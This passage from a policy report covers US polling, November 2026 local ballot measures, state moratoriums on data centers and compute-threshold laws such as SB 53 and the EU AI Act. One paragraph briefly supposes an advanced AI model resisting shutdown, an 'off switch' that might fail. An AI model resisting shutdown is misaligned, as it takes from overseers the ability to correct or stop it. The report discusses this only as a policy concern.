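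The finding is hard to reconcile with Gallup's list of reasons, in which only 14 percent of opponents expressed generally negative views of AI. The two results could both hold if people distinguish the industry from the technology, since a person can resent the companies for secrecy and higher bills without worrying about superintelligence. In ARI's poll, 80 percent agreed that large technology companies have too much power over local communities in negotiations about data centers. If the experiment picked up that resentment, compensation from the companies would help less than government-enforced rules.

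Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*, report that views also changed when questions in a February Politico poll associated projects with President Trump. The same offer of bill relief might therefore win over some Republicans and put off some Democrats if it came from his administration.

### The argument that China will overtake

The argument that America must keep building data centers to stay ahead of China has fared poorly in polls. Power 107's *Data center opposition more important than competition with China* describes a Noble Predictive Insights poll that had respondents weigh competition with China against the strain data centers cause. Only 29 percent sided with competing. Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 41 percent for competing and 44 percent saying the costs weren't worth it, while Harris voters rejected the argument by 63 to 19 percent.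 When the Rainey Center tested eight arguments for data centers, those about taxes, jobs and inflation did better than the one about China.

The China argument may work better against limits on AI itself. The AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and told respondents that opponents feared slowing down while "adversaries like China" carried on without restrictions. Fifty-five percent supported the idea and 26 percent opposed it, the weakest result among the survey's eight support-or-oppose questions. Republicans supported it by 49 to 33 percent. The question also mentioned foreign influence over American companies, so the China argument may not fully explain the result.

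Responses to a separate question were more favorable to opponents of a pause. When asked about their main goal in AI policy, 71 percent of respondents chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 percent chose giving developers freedom to innovate. Supporters of regulation can cite this as evidence that voters put security first, but opponents of a compute cap could also cite it and argue that a cap would give up that strategic advantage.

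Voters can find arguments against a prohibition convincing and still support it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, who read briefings and the best arguments from both sides before answering. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons convincing, including the claim that restraint could give enemies the upper hand. Yet 74 percent favored the treaty, down from 81 percent in 2024.

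A treaty binds rivals too, at least formally, while the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt American development without waiting for an agreement. The Maryland result is therefore stronger evidence of support for an international cap than for a domestic one. None of these surveys directly tests the argument that a pause or cap would help China, which is a serious gap because opponents are likely to make that argument often.

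### What opponents could offer against a cap

Cheaper electricity would not reassure someone who fears losing control of AI, so opponents of a compute cap would have to offer a way to make AI safer without halting its development. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71 percent supported a bill requiring safety tests before companies release their most powerful systems, and 13 percent opposed it. For a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, 86 percent were in favor and 6 percent were opposed.

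Voters also apparently keep supporting testing after they hear arguments against it. In the Maryland survey, respondents evaluated arguments about regulating AI that makes decisions in areas such as healthcare and hiring. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, but 77 to 84 percent found the arguments in favor convincing, and 79 percent ended up supporting a government test before such programs go into use. Support was 81 percent in 2024, and Republicans and Democrats were about equally supportive. These programs are not necessarily the giant models that a cap targets.

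The theories discussed earlier suggested that concessions would reduce support for a freeze much more than support for a cap. That looks wrong for AI safety laws, but it may still be right for voluntary concessions by companies. Voters preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent. A developer can promise to pay for a substation without new legislation, but it would probably have to accept binding rules to reduce support for a cap.

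Federal standards set in law could outlast the government that passed them. Survey respondents were told that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, exists only by executive action, so a future administration could weaken it. Sixty-four percent supported establishing it in law, with almost no difference between the parties. Federal standards could also help the industry obtain preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Only 16 percent would bar states outright from regulating AI, but 50 percent would let them regulate until Congress passes a law.

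Voters can check whether they got bill relief by comparing their electricity bills from year to year, but they can't test whether a company's off switch would work on an advanced model that resisted shutdown. The question didn't specify how the switch would work, and the AI Policy Institute notes that researchers still regard reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. If officials refused to allow larger models until someone solved it, the requirement could stop development much as a cap would. If they accepted a company's assurance, the public would have little way to tell that the switch was faulty until it failed.

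## Ballot measures and the November 2026 elections

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 town, city and county ballot measures on data centers and favored tighter limits in 40 of them. Most of these votes had legal consequences, unlike poll responses. None of the measures proposed a statewide or national freeze.

In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) sorts the measures by type for Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a restriction.

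| What the measure proposed | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Ban large data centers, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Require a public vote on certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| Apply zoning rules to unincorporated land | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
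| Require financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Express opposition (advisory) | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Express support (advisory) | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Open particular land to data centers | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada | Rejected |
| Uphold a town's terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Rejected |
| Require extra review of industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

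Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, so officials may ignore those results. Thirty-one of the other 32 went against developers. Just over half of the 41 measures were in Ohio.

### Why the counts differ

News reports also give totals of 47 and 50. The figure of 41 covers only November 3. Voters had decided six measures earlier in the year, all in favor of limits, which brought the 2026 total to 47 by mid-November, according to McCauley (2026) in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Chen, in *Election results 2026*, takes the figure of 50 from a Ballotpedia scorecard. It evidently includes three votes then scheduled for December. A fourth December vote later raised the total to 51.

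The polling firm Redbud Consulting counted at least 45 measures on November 3 ballots, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The firm's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) draws on county election offices and local news as well as Ballotpedia's list, so it probably includes a few measures that Ballotpedia missed.

Some reports also exaggerate what voters approved. The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is misleading because no state held a statewide vote and localities in only five of the ten adopted a full or partial ban. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, who write for the progressive media group More Perfect Union, refer to 47 "data center moratoriums", but only three of the November measures on Ballotpedia's list were moratoriums.

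### What the restrictions say

Many of the partial bans limit a site's electrical demand. The usual limit is 25 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. That allows what most people would consider a normal data center, but the 40-megawatt hall in the earlier training example would be too large. MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that many developers of AI sites want more than 25 megawatts.

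Critics of the 25-megawatt limits say that the number has no clear technical basis and relies on outdated figures for the size of a typical site, and that officials will find demand hard to measure. Opponents of a compute cap could make similar complaints about 10^25 FLOP. Voters approved the 25-megawatt limits anyway, which suggests that a proposal with a somewhat arbitrary number can pass if people understand what it is meant to keep out.

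One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on "high-impact data centers", those that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. The Microsoft site in Iowa mentioned earlier used about 380,000 gallons a day, nearly four times the limit. A developer could probably still build a large site in that part of Kansas with a cooling system that uses less water.

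Other measures let voters decide on each project. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires one for any project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that voters in Wilmington, Ohio, refused to rezone four areas of land where a developer had proposed a $6 billion data center.

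Two of the earlier votes followed the same pattern. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent of voters chose to require public approval for large tax incremental districts, which use future growth in property taxes to help pay for development. In June, Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted on California's first permanent data-center ban. *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026) reported that early results pointed to an easy win. An advocacy group quoted in FXBG Advance's *AI Data Centers* puts the final vote at 88 percent in favor.

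### How far the margins can be trusted

Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on the local measures, 77 percent of them for restriction. That is higher than support for a freeze in most polls, but a ballot measure has no "not sure" option. Among poll respondents who took a side, support was only slightly below 77 percent.

The places that voted were also not typical. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so they needed enough angry residents to collect signatures. Towns where residents welcome their data center, or have never heard of one, have no reason to hold a vote. Ohio gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Several towns there passed restrictions with more than 70 percent of the vote, while a statewide poll in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) found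 57 percent of adults in favor of legal restrictions and megawatt limits. Undecided people in the poll must account for some of that gap.

Some measures never reached the ballot. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data center. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Joplin, Missouri, organizers collected only about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. Counting only the votes that took place leaves out these defeats for data-center opponents.

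The most ambitious attempt was a proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts throughout Ohio. Its supporters needed more than 413,000 valid signatures by July 1, and it did not qualify for the ballot, though it may return in a later year. A statewide vote would have been much better evidence of public opinion on a national freeze, because it would have included people with no project nearby.

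Like most polls, the ballot measures offered voters no milder alternative. Residents of a town with a proposed ban could vote yes or no, but could not choose a data center that paid for its own power lines. The forced-choice polls suggest that many would have taken that option. In Perry, Ohio, voters approved a measure that only required financial guarantees from developers who wanted certain tax incentives, so at least some communities will approve conditions short of a ban.

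### Where voters sided with developers

Applied Digital is building a large data center in Harwood, a town of about 800 people near Fargo, with Oracle as the expected customer. Construction began less than a month after residents learned of the project in September 2025. A residents' group collected 91 signatures in three days, more than twice the number required, for a ballot measure that would have added a review of industrial developments. About three-quarters of the roughly 430 voters rejected it.

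The mayor and the local chamber of commerce had campaigned against the measure. A councilman told The Straits Times that the company might have tried to remove its site from the town's boundaries, taking the tax revenue with it. The organizer, Michael Swartz, blamed the town's wording of the question and said "even I would've voted no".

Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, also sided with a developer on December 1, when they allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds for a data center owned by Serverfarm, according to Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. A city issues such bonds on a company's behalf, and the company repays them. The city council had approved the financing in July, and residents collected 425 signatures for each of two referendums to challenge it. The votes did not directly decide whether the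 company could build.

Construction was already under way in both towns, so residents were mainly deciding whether to keep the money a data center would bring, rather than whether to have one. Two small towns are too few to generalize from, but their votes fit the polls in which compensation reduced opposition. They also suggest that opponents are more likely to win before a builder arrives.

Clarksville's two measures bring the total for the year to 49, with 46 for limits and three for development. Two more votes were due in December. Hollis, Maine, was to decide on December 8 whether to pause new or expanded data centers for 180 days. Mandan, North Dakota, was to vote on December 15 on a ban on data centers of 25 megawatts or more, in response to a planned project that still needed the city's approval.

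### Vested rights and repeal

A local ban usually can't stop a project that already has vested rights, because it would be unfair to change the rules on a company that has spent money in reliance on a valid permit. States differ on when these rights begin. In many, the developer must hold a permit and have done substantial work, while in others a complete application is enough. A measure that passes in November may therefore have no effect on the project that prompted it.

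This gives developers a reason to hurry. The advocacy group quoted by FXBG Advance describes a developer in Upper Hanover Township, Pennsylvania, who beat new rules by a few hours, though neighbors later defeated him. Vested rights also benefit owners who already have approvals. The National Law Review reports early market commentary that existing and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable, as Wilson's idea of client politics would suggest.

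A voter-approved measure can be harder to undo than a council ordinance, which the council can normally repeal at an ordinary meeting. Residents of Mason, Michigan, thought the city's data-center rules were too weak and petitioned for a vote on them. The council repealed the rules 4 to 2 and avoided the referendum. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass the rules again at its next meeting.

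Voters can take that power away from a council. Ten Ohio cities and villages restricted large data centers by amending their charters (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A charter works as a local constitution, which an Ohio council can't change without another public vote. The Kansas measure's own wording gives it the same protection. A new mayor and council who wanted data centers would have to campaign publicly for repeal, and opponents could explain to voters what was at stake.

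The measures differ in durability. Maine's pauses expire after six months unless renewed. Wilmington voters rejected particular rezonings, so a developer could propose building on other land. State law determines whether a council may later amend an ordinary ordinance that voters approved. Courts can also strike down local measures, and state legislatures can preempt them.

A national freeze could not gain this advantage, because the United States has no national referendum. S. 4214 and the pause at 10^25 FLOP would both be ordinary laws that a later Congress could repeal. The ballot results therefore show how a local freeze can survive a change of local government, which is a much smaller achievement than surviving a new president and Congress.

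The results count against an earlier prediction that local freezes would seldom become permanent bans. In November, 17 measures banned all or most large data centers, and only three imposed a temporary pause. It is too early to know how many of the bans will survive lawsuits and state preemption.

### Candidates who ran against data centers

Several Democrats who had campaigned for limits on data centers won prominent races.

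| Race | Winner | Position on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas governor | Gina Hinojosa | Immediate moratorium until the state adopts rules |
| Georgia governor | Keisha Lance Bottoms | Statewide pause on construction |
| Maine governor | Hannah Pingree | Statewide pause on construction |
| Ohio senator | Sherrod Brown | Moratorium |
| Texas senator | James Talarico | End the state's sales tax exemption |
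| Michigan senator | Abdul El-Sayed | Local moratorium and federal regulation |
| Michigan, 7th House district | William Lawrence | Moratorium on new data centers |

The most direct confrontation was in Ohio, where Brown's advertisements called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". As lieutenant governor, Husted had backed more than $2.5 billion in tax exemptions for developers, according to Slade and colleagues. Arnold thought voters could punish politicians for this kind of traceable record. Brown won 50 to 45.1 percent in a state that President Trump had carried three times.

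Democrats won almost everywhere, so Brown might have won without mentioning data centers. By November 5 the party had gained a net 262 state legislative seats, and Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber. According to CBS News (2026), exit polls showed that economic issues hurt Trump's party. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, cautioned against assuming a direct link between the local measures and the Senate race.

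The candidates also differed less on data centers than the advertisements suggest. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, whom Hinojosa defeated, had paused new data-center connections to the state's power grid. Many Republican candidates for Congress had distanced themselves from unrestricted construction by election day, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line stances as part of the winning Democrats' platforms in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, but those platforms covered many other subjects.

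Georgia's Public Service Commission may be the better test, since it regulates electricity rates and has little to do with most national issues. Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025 after campaigns focused on data centers and power bills. In November 2026 they won a third, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. But voters angry about their bills could have punished the incumbents whether or not data centers had caused the increase.

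More Perfect Union counted at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had supported a federal data-center moratorium, 17 of whom flipped a seat. It also counted six governors, four of whom flipped theirs. These figures come from a group that campaigns against the industry, and they leave out moratorium supporters who lost. If most Democrats in competitive districts supported a moratorium, many would have won in a year like this one. Slade and colleagues don't compare the winners with similar Democrats who took no position, which would show whether the issue helped. The 30 congressional winners who didn't flip a seat are even weaker evidence that it did.

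The count is more useful as a guide to the next Congress. In June, the House version of the freeze bill had nine cosponsors. If 47 members keep their promises, support will have grown considerably, but they would still be fewer than one in ten members of Congress. Some may also prefer a narrower bill than S. 4214. Trump supports building data centers, so a freeze would probably need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

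### Exit polls and the weight of the issue

Exit polls seem to disagree about how much data centers mattered. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. But Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

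Both findings can be true because a voter who considers each issue separately can call ten of them major factors, but only one can be the main reason for a vote. About nine in ten voters gave similar importance to the economy, the cost of living, corruption and the state of democracy, according to CBS News (2026). The August poll in Wisconsin found a similar gap between support for a ban and the issue's rank among voters' concerns.

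Data centers are therefore a moderately important issue to voters at best. A legislator who voted to lift a freeze would probably lose few votes for that reason alone, though a few votes could matter in a close race. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, Cygnal's respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A new majority that wants to please its voters has some reason to act on data centers, even if it did not win because of the issue.

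Survey researchers polled 1,000 adults in August 2026 and reported the results in Talking Points Memo. Among those who opposed a local data center, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats after the researchers accounted for partisanship, ideology and demographics.

This fits the idea that the issue won votes for Democrats, but people who had already decided to vote against Trump's party may have turned against data centers because he promotes them. A single survey can't show which came first. Researchers would need to interview the same people before and after the candidates took up the issue.

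Opposition to local data centers persisted after the campaign ended. In mid-November, 57 percent of likely voters opposed a data center in their community, up from 52 percent in July, and 35 percent supported one, according to Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

### Limits on training in the campaign

The November measures dealt with land, power, water and money, and none of those on Ballotpedia's list restricted what AI developers may train. A town that imposed such a restriction would achieve little, since a company could run the same training elsewhere. The votes therefore don't directly show whether the public supports a compute cap.

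Lawrence, who co-founded the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate organization, unseated the Republican representative Tom Barrett in Michigan's 7th district. Slade and colleagues list his plans as a moratorium on new data centers, rules to protect residents and the environment, and a national program for people who lose their jobs to AI. They list no AI pause or limit on training. Even if he supports one, his result could not show whether that position gained or lost him votes, because the same voters were also judging his positions on data centers and electricity bills.

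Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control" and were not angry about any specific thing AI was doing. A candidate could appeal to that feeling to argue for an AI pause, but in 2026 El-Sayed and many others linked data centers to the cost of living instead.

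## Laws and orders that passed, were vetoed or were revoked

In early December 2026, no American state appeared to have enacted a data-center freeze by statute, though several of the governors elected in November had promised statewide freezes. The existing freezes came from governors' orders and from towns, cities and counties. No jurisdiction appeared to have enacted a cap on training compute, although California and the European Union had compute thresholds in force.

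Most of these measures are so new that the officials who adopted them have not yet been succeeded by anyone who wanted to end them. But the vetoes and revocations so far show who had the power to stop each measure and how much effort it took.

### Maine's vetoed moratorium

Maine nearly enacted the first statewide freeze in April 2026. Its bill, LD 307, would have stopped state and local governments from issuing permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Maine Gov. Mills Ripped for Veto of Landmark AI Data Center Moratorium*. A state council would have studied the data centers' effects in the meantime. Both chambers passed the bill with support from both parties, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24.

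In EIN Presswire's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project, a $550 million data center on the site of a paper mill in Jay that closed in 2023. The mill had accounted for about 22 percent of the town's tax base, and the data center was expected to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. Legislators had already voted down an amendment to exempt it.

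The traceability that Arnold described usually helps a freeze, but in Maine it helped the developer. People in Jay would have known which project they had lost and who had signed the bill, while the households that might have paid more for electricity were spread across the state.

*Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* (O'Connor, 2026) describes emails in which the developer asked for local letters to give Mills "cover" for a veto. In her statement, Mills cited letters from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce. Jay's officials might have written to her anyway, since they had worked on the project for two years.

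Overriding the veto would have required a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and earlier votes on the bill had fallen short of that. The bill's sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, warned that a non-emergency law introduced in 2027 could not take effect until November of that year, according to NEPM's *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026). LD 307 would have expired that same month. On the day of the veto, Mills signed a separate bill, LD 713, that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives.

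The next governor, Hannah Pingree, campaigned for a statewide pause. Nine days after the election, two Democratic legislators who had supported LD 307 announced a new plan to regulate data centers (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). The change of government therefore favors a freeze in Maine.

### New York's order and the bill it displaced

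On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year freeze. The bill would suspend state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Its permanent rules would require data centers to pay their own electricity and water rates, use 90 percent renewable energy by 2040 and fund local benefits such as heat pumps and broadband, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026). They would also require builders to pay prevailing wages.

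Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, neither signed nor vetoed the bill that summer. On July 14 she issued Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state with a freeze of any kind. The order requires the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for data centers that use or could use at least 50 megawatts. It exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

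The difference between the 20-megawatt threshold in the legislature's bill and the 50-megawatt threshold in Hochul's order matters for AI training. The bill would freeze a 40-megawatt hall like the one in the earlier example, but a company could still get state permits for it under the order.

A larger project may also fall outside the order if it needs only local permits. The order does not affect zoning or building permits issued by local governments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The firm also considers it unsettled whether developers who have already invested heavily have vested rights, and whether a governor may suspend permits this way.

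News reports and some law firms describe the pause as lasting up to a year, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no such limit in the order. The pause ends when a state agency completes an environmental study, and the order sets no deadline for that study. A governor could therefore shorten the pause by pressing the agency to finish quickly, or prolong it by letting the work continue slowly.

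In May, Gov. Hochul told reporters that "we're not talking about a full-out moratorium here", according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). Two months later she ordered one, and she promoted it heavily in the closing months of her reelection campaign. New York had not attracted the largest data centers, according to The News Minute's *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow*, so the order may have done her little harm with the industry's supporters. But developers had asked to connect about 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, enough for 300 halls like the one in the example.

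In late November, Governor Hochul had not yet acted on the legislature's stricter bill and had until the end of the year to do so, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* judged a veto likely because her order already existed. A veto would also block the bill's permanent rules, leaving New York with a freeze that the governor can revoke alone.

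### The pause in Texas

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had welcomed the AI industry to his state, but in August 2026 he paused approval of new data-center connections to the power grid and ordered the grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every project requesting one. On September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits for data centers until ERCOT "completes its review".

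From the start, some construction permits went through despite the environmental pause. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that two advocacy groups noticed this in October. The regulator suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and required applications on paper.

Abbott lost the election on November 3. Ten days later his office told the regulator that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and reviews of environmental permits resumed after a pause of less than eight weeks. ERCOT had answers from 93 percent of 465 projects, but its findings were not due until December 10, so reviews resumed before the public had seen any results. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* cites a report that the regulator soon issued an air permit for SpaceX's planned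 $24 billion data center.

Abbott's pause shows that public pressure can make even a governor who supports the industry stop projects temporarily. It also shows that a freeze is weak when one official decides whether its condition has been met. Ending the pause didn't require a repeal, because the governor's office could announce that it had the relevant information.

His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January. The investment bank TD Cowen expects the late permits to strengthen demands that she take a firm stand, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*. Companies that obtain permits before January may be able to claim vested rights against any restrictions she imposes.

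### Other states and local pauses

Legislators had proposed moratoriums in at least a dozen states by July 2026, but The News Minute reported that the proposals had not gotten far. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* counts more than 300 bills on data centers in general, many of which would presumably regulate data centers without stopping construction.

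Governors have also vetoed milder bills, even though the polls suggest that voters often prefer consumer protection to a ban. Phil Scott, Vermont's Republican governor, vetoed H.727, which was not a moratorium. James (2026) argues in *Scott's data center veto was a mistake* that the bill would have protected Vermont's electricity customers from the costs of large AI data centers.

New Mexico may be the next state to pass a freeze. When four Democrats proposed one in July, colleagues called it "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). By December the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, had promised to pause new large projects by executive order on her first day, and legislators were drafting a moratorium that might last 18 months, though a few wanted a permanent ban.

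The moratorium's original supporters are worried about some of the new ones. Nathan Small, who chairs the House budget committee, was an early backer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus that will serve Oracle and OpenAI. He now supports a moratorium while the state writes its rules. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the four original sponsors, accuses House leaders who brought in Project Jupiter of joining the effort to weaken it. Small says he changed his position because constituents were concerned about electricity prices and water. Whatever his motive, a moratorium that passes with the votes of legislators like him may lead to fairly lenient rules.

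Local officials have been quicker to act. Seattle, New Orleans and other cities have paused data centers, and Butts lists eight Maine towns, including Wells and Wiscasset, that acted on their own without a state freeze. Maine law limits a town's moratorium to 180 days, but the town may extend it by up to 180 days at a time if the problem persists and officials are making reasonable progress toward solving it.

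Many local freezes probably stop very little construction. *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Dover-Foxcroft considered a six-month ban although developers were unlikely to build there. A town like that gives up almost nothing by adopting a freeze, so the number of local freezes is a poor guide to how much computing capacity they delay.

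| Freeze | Who acted | Which data centers | When it ends | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, LD 307 | Legislature | 20 megawatts or more | November 2027 | Vetoed in April |
| New York, legislature's bill | Legislature | 20 megawatts or more | After one year | Awaiting the governor's decision |
| New York, Executive Order 62 | Governor | 50 megawatts or more, if they need certain state permits | When a state study is complete | In force since July |
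| Texas, grid connections | Governor | All that seek a connection | When the audit is complete | Audit findings due December 10 |
| Texas, environmental permits | Governor | All | When the grid operator completes its review | Ended in mid-November |
| New Mexico, proposed | Legislators | Large-scale sites | Possibly after 18 months | Session begins in January |
| Pauses in Maine towns | Towns | Varies | After 180 days, unless extended | Some in force |

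### Compute thresholds in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, made 10^26 operations a familiar threshold in American AI policy. Companies using more than that to train a model had to tell the federal government about their plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests, but the order did not prohibit training runs of any size. It set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

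President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, so the reporting requirement lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports but had not finished it. Even a finished regulation might not have survived. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that would have required a license to export the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models trained with 10^26 operations or more. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the new administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

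California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a written safety plan and the ability to shut a model down completely, and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

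Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. He evidently accepted a compute threshold when it triggered lighter requirements. Developers above the threshold with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who disclose dangers. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

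New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, changed in a similar way. The legislature's version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Both governors accepted a duty to disclose but rejected the prohibition. A compute cap would be stricter than what they rejected, because it would apply even if no one could show that the model was dangerous.

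Illinois legislators also took up a frontier-AI bill, SB 315. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which set a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations and would have required public safety plans and incident reports. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, and he plans to bring the bill back.

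### The European threshold, and whether any law is a ceiling

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

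The 10^25 threshold therefore has very different effects in the European law and in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The American bill would stop the training run in the earlier example on its tenth day. The European law would let the developer continue for the remaining 86 days, and would impose no extra duties if the run were ten times larger.

The European Commission comes closer to a ban when it uses its power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk. But this power applies to placing the model on the European market, and it depends on the model's risk rather than the number of operations used to train it. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold without a new act, unless the European Parliament or the member states object, so the threshold could rise as hardware improves.

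| Compute threshold | Operations | Main duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 1047 | More than 10^26, and over $100 million in cost | Safety plan, shutdown ability, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
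| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Utah, HB 286 | More than 10^26 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Failed; sponsor plans to reintroduce it |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents | In force since August 2025 |

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

For the thresholds in California and New York, the main threat from Washington is preemption. Congress and the Trump administration have tried several routes since 2025:

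- House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025.
- Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- A White House framework in March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
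- A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.
- The Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 that would treat some state AI laws as already preempted where they conflict with federal regulation.

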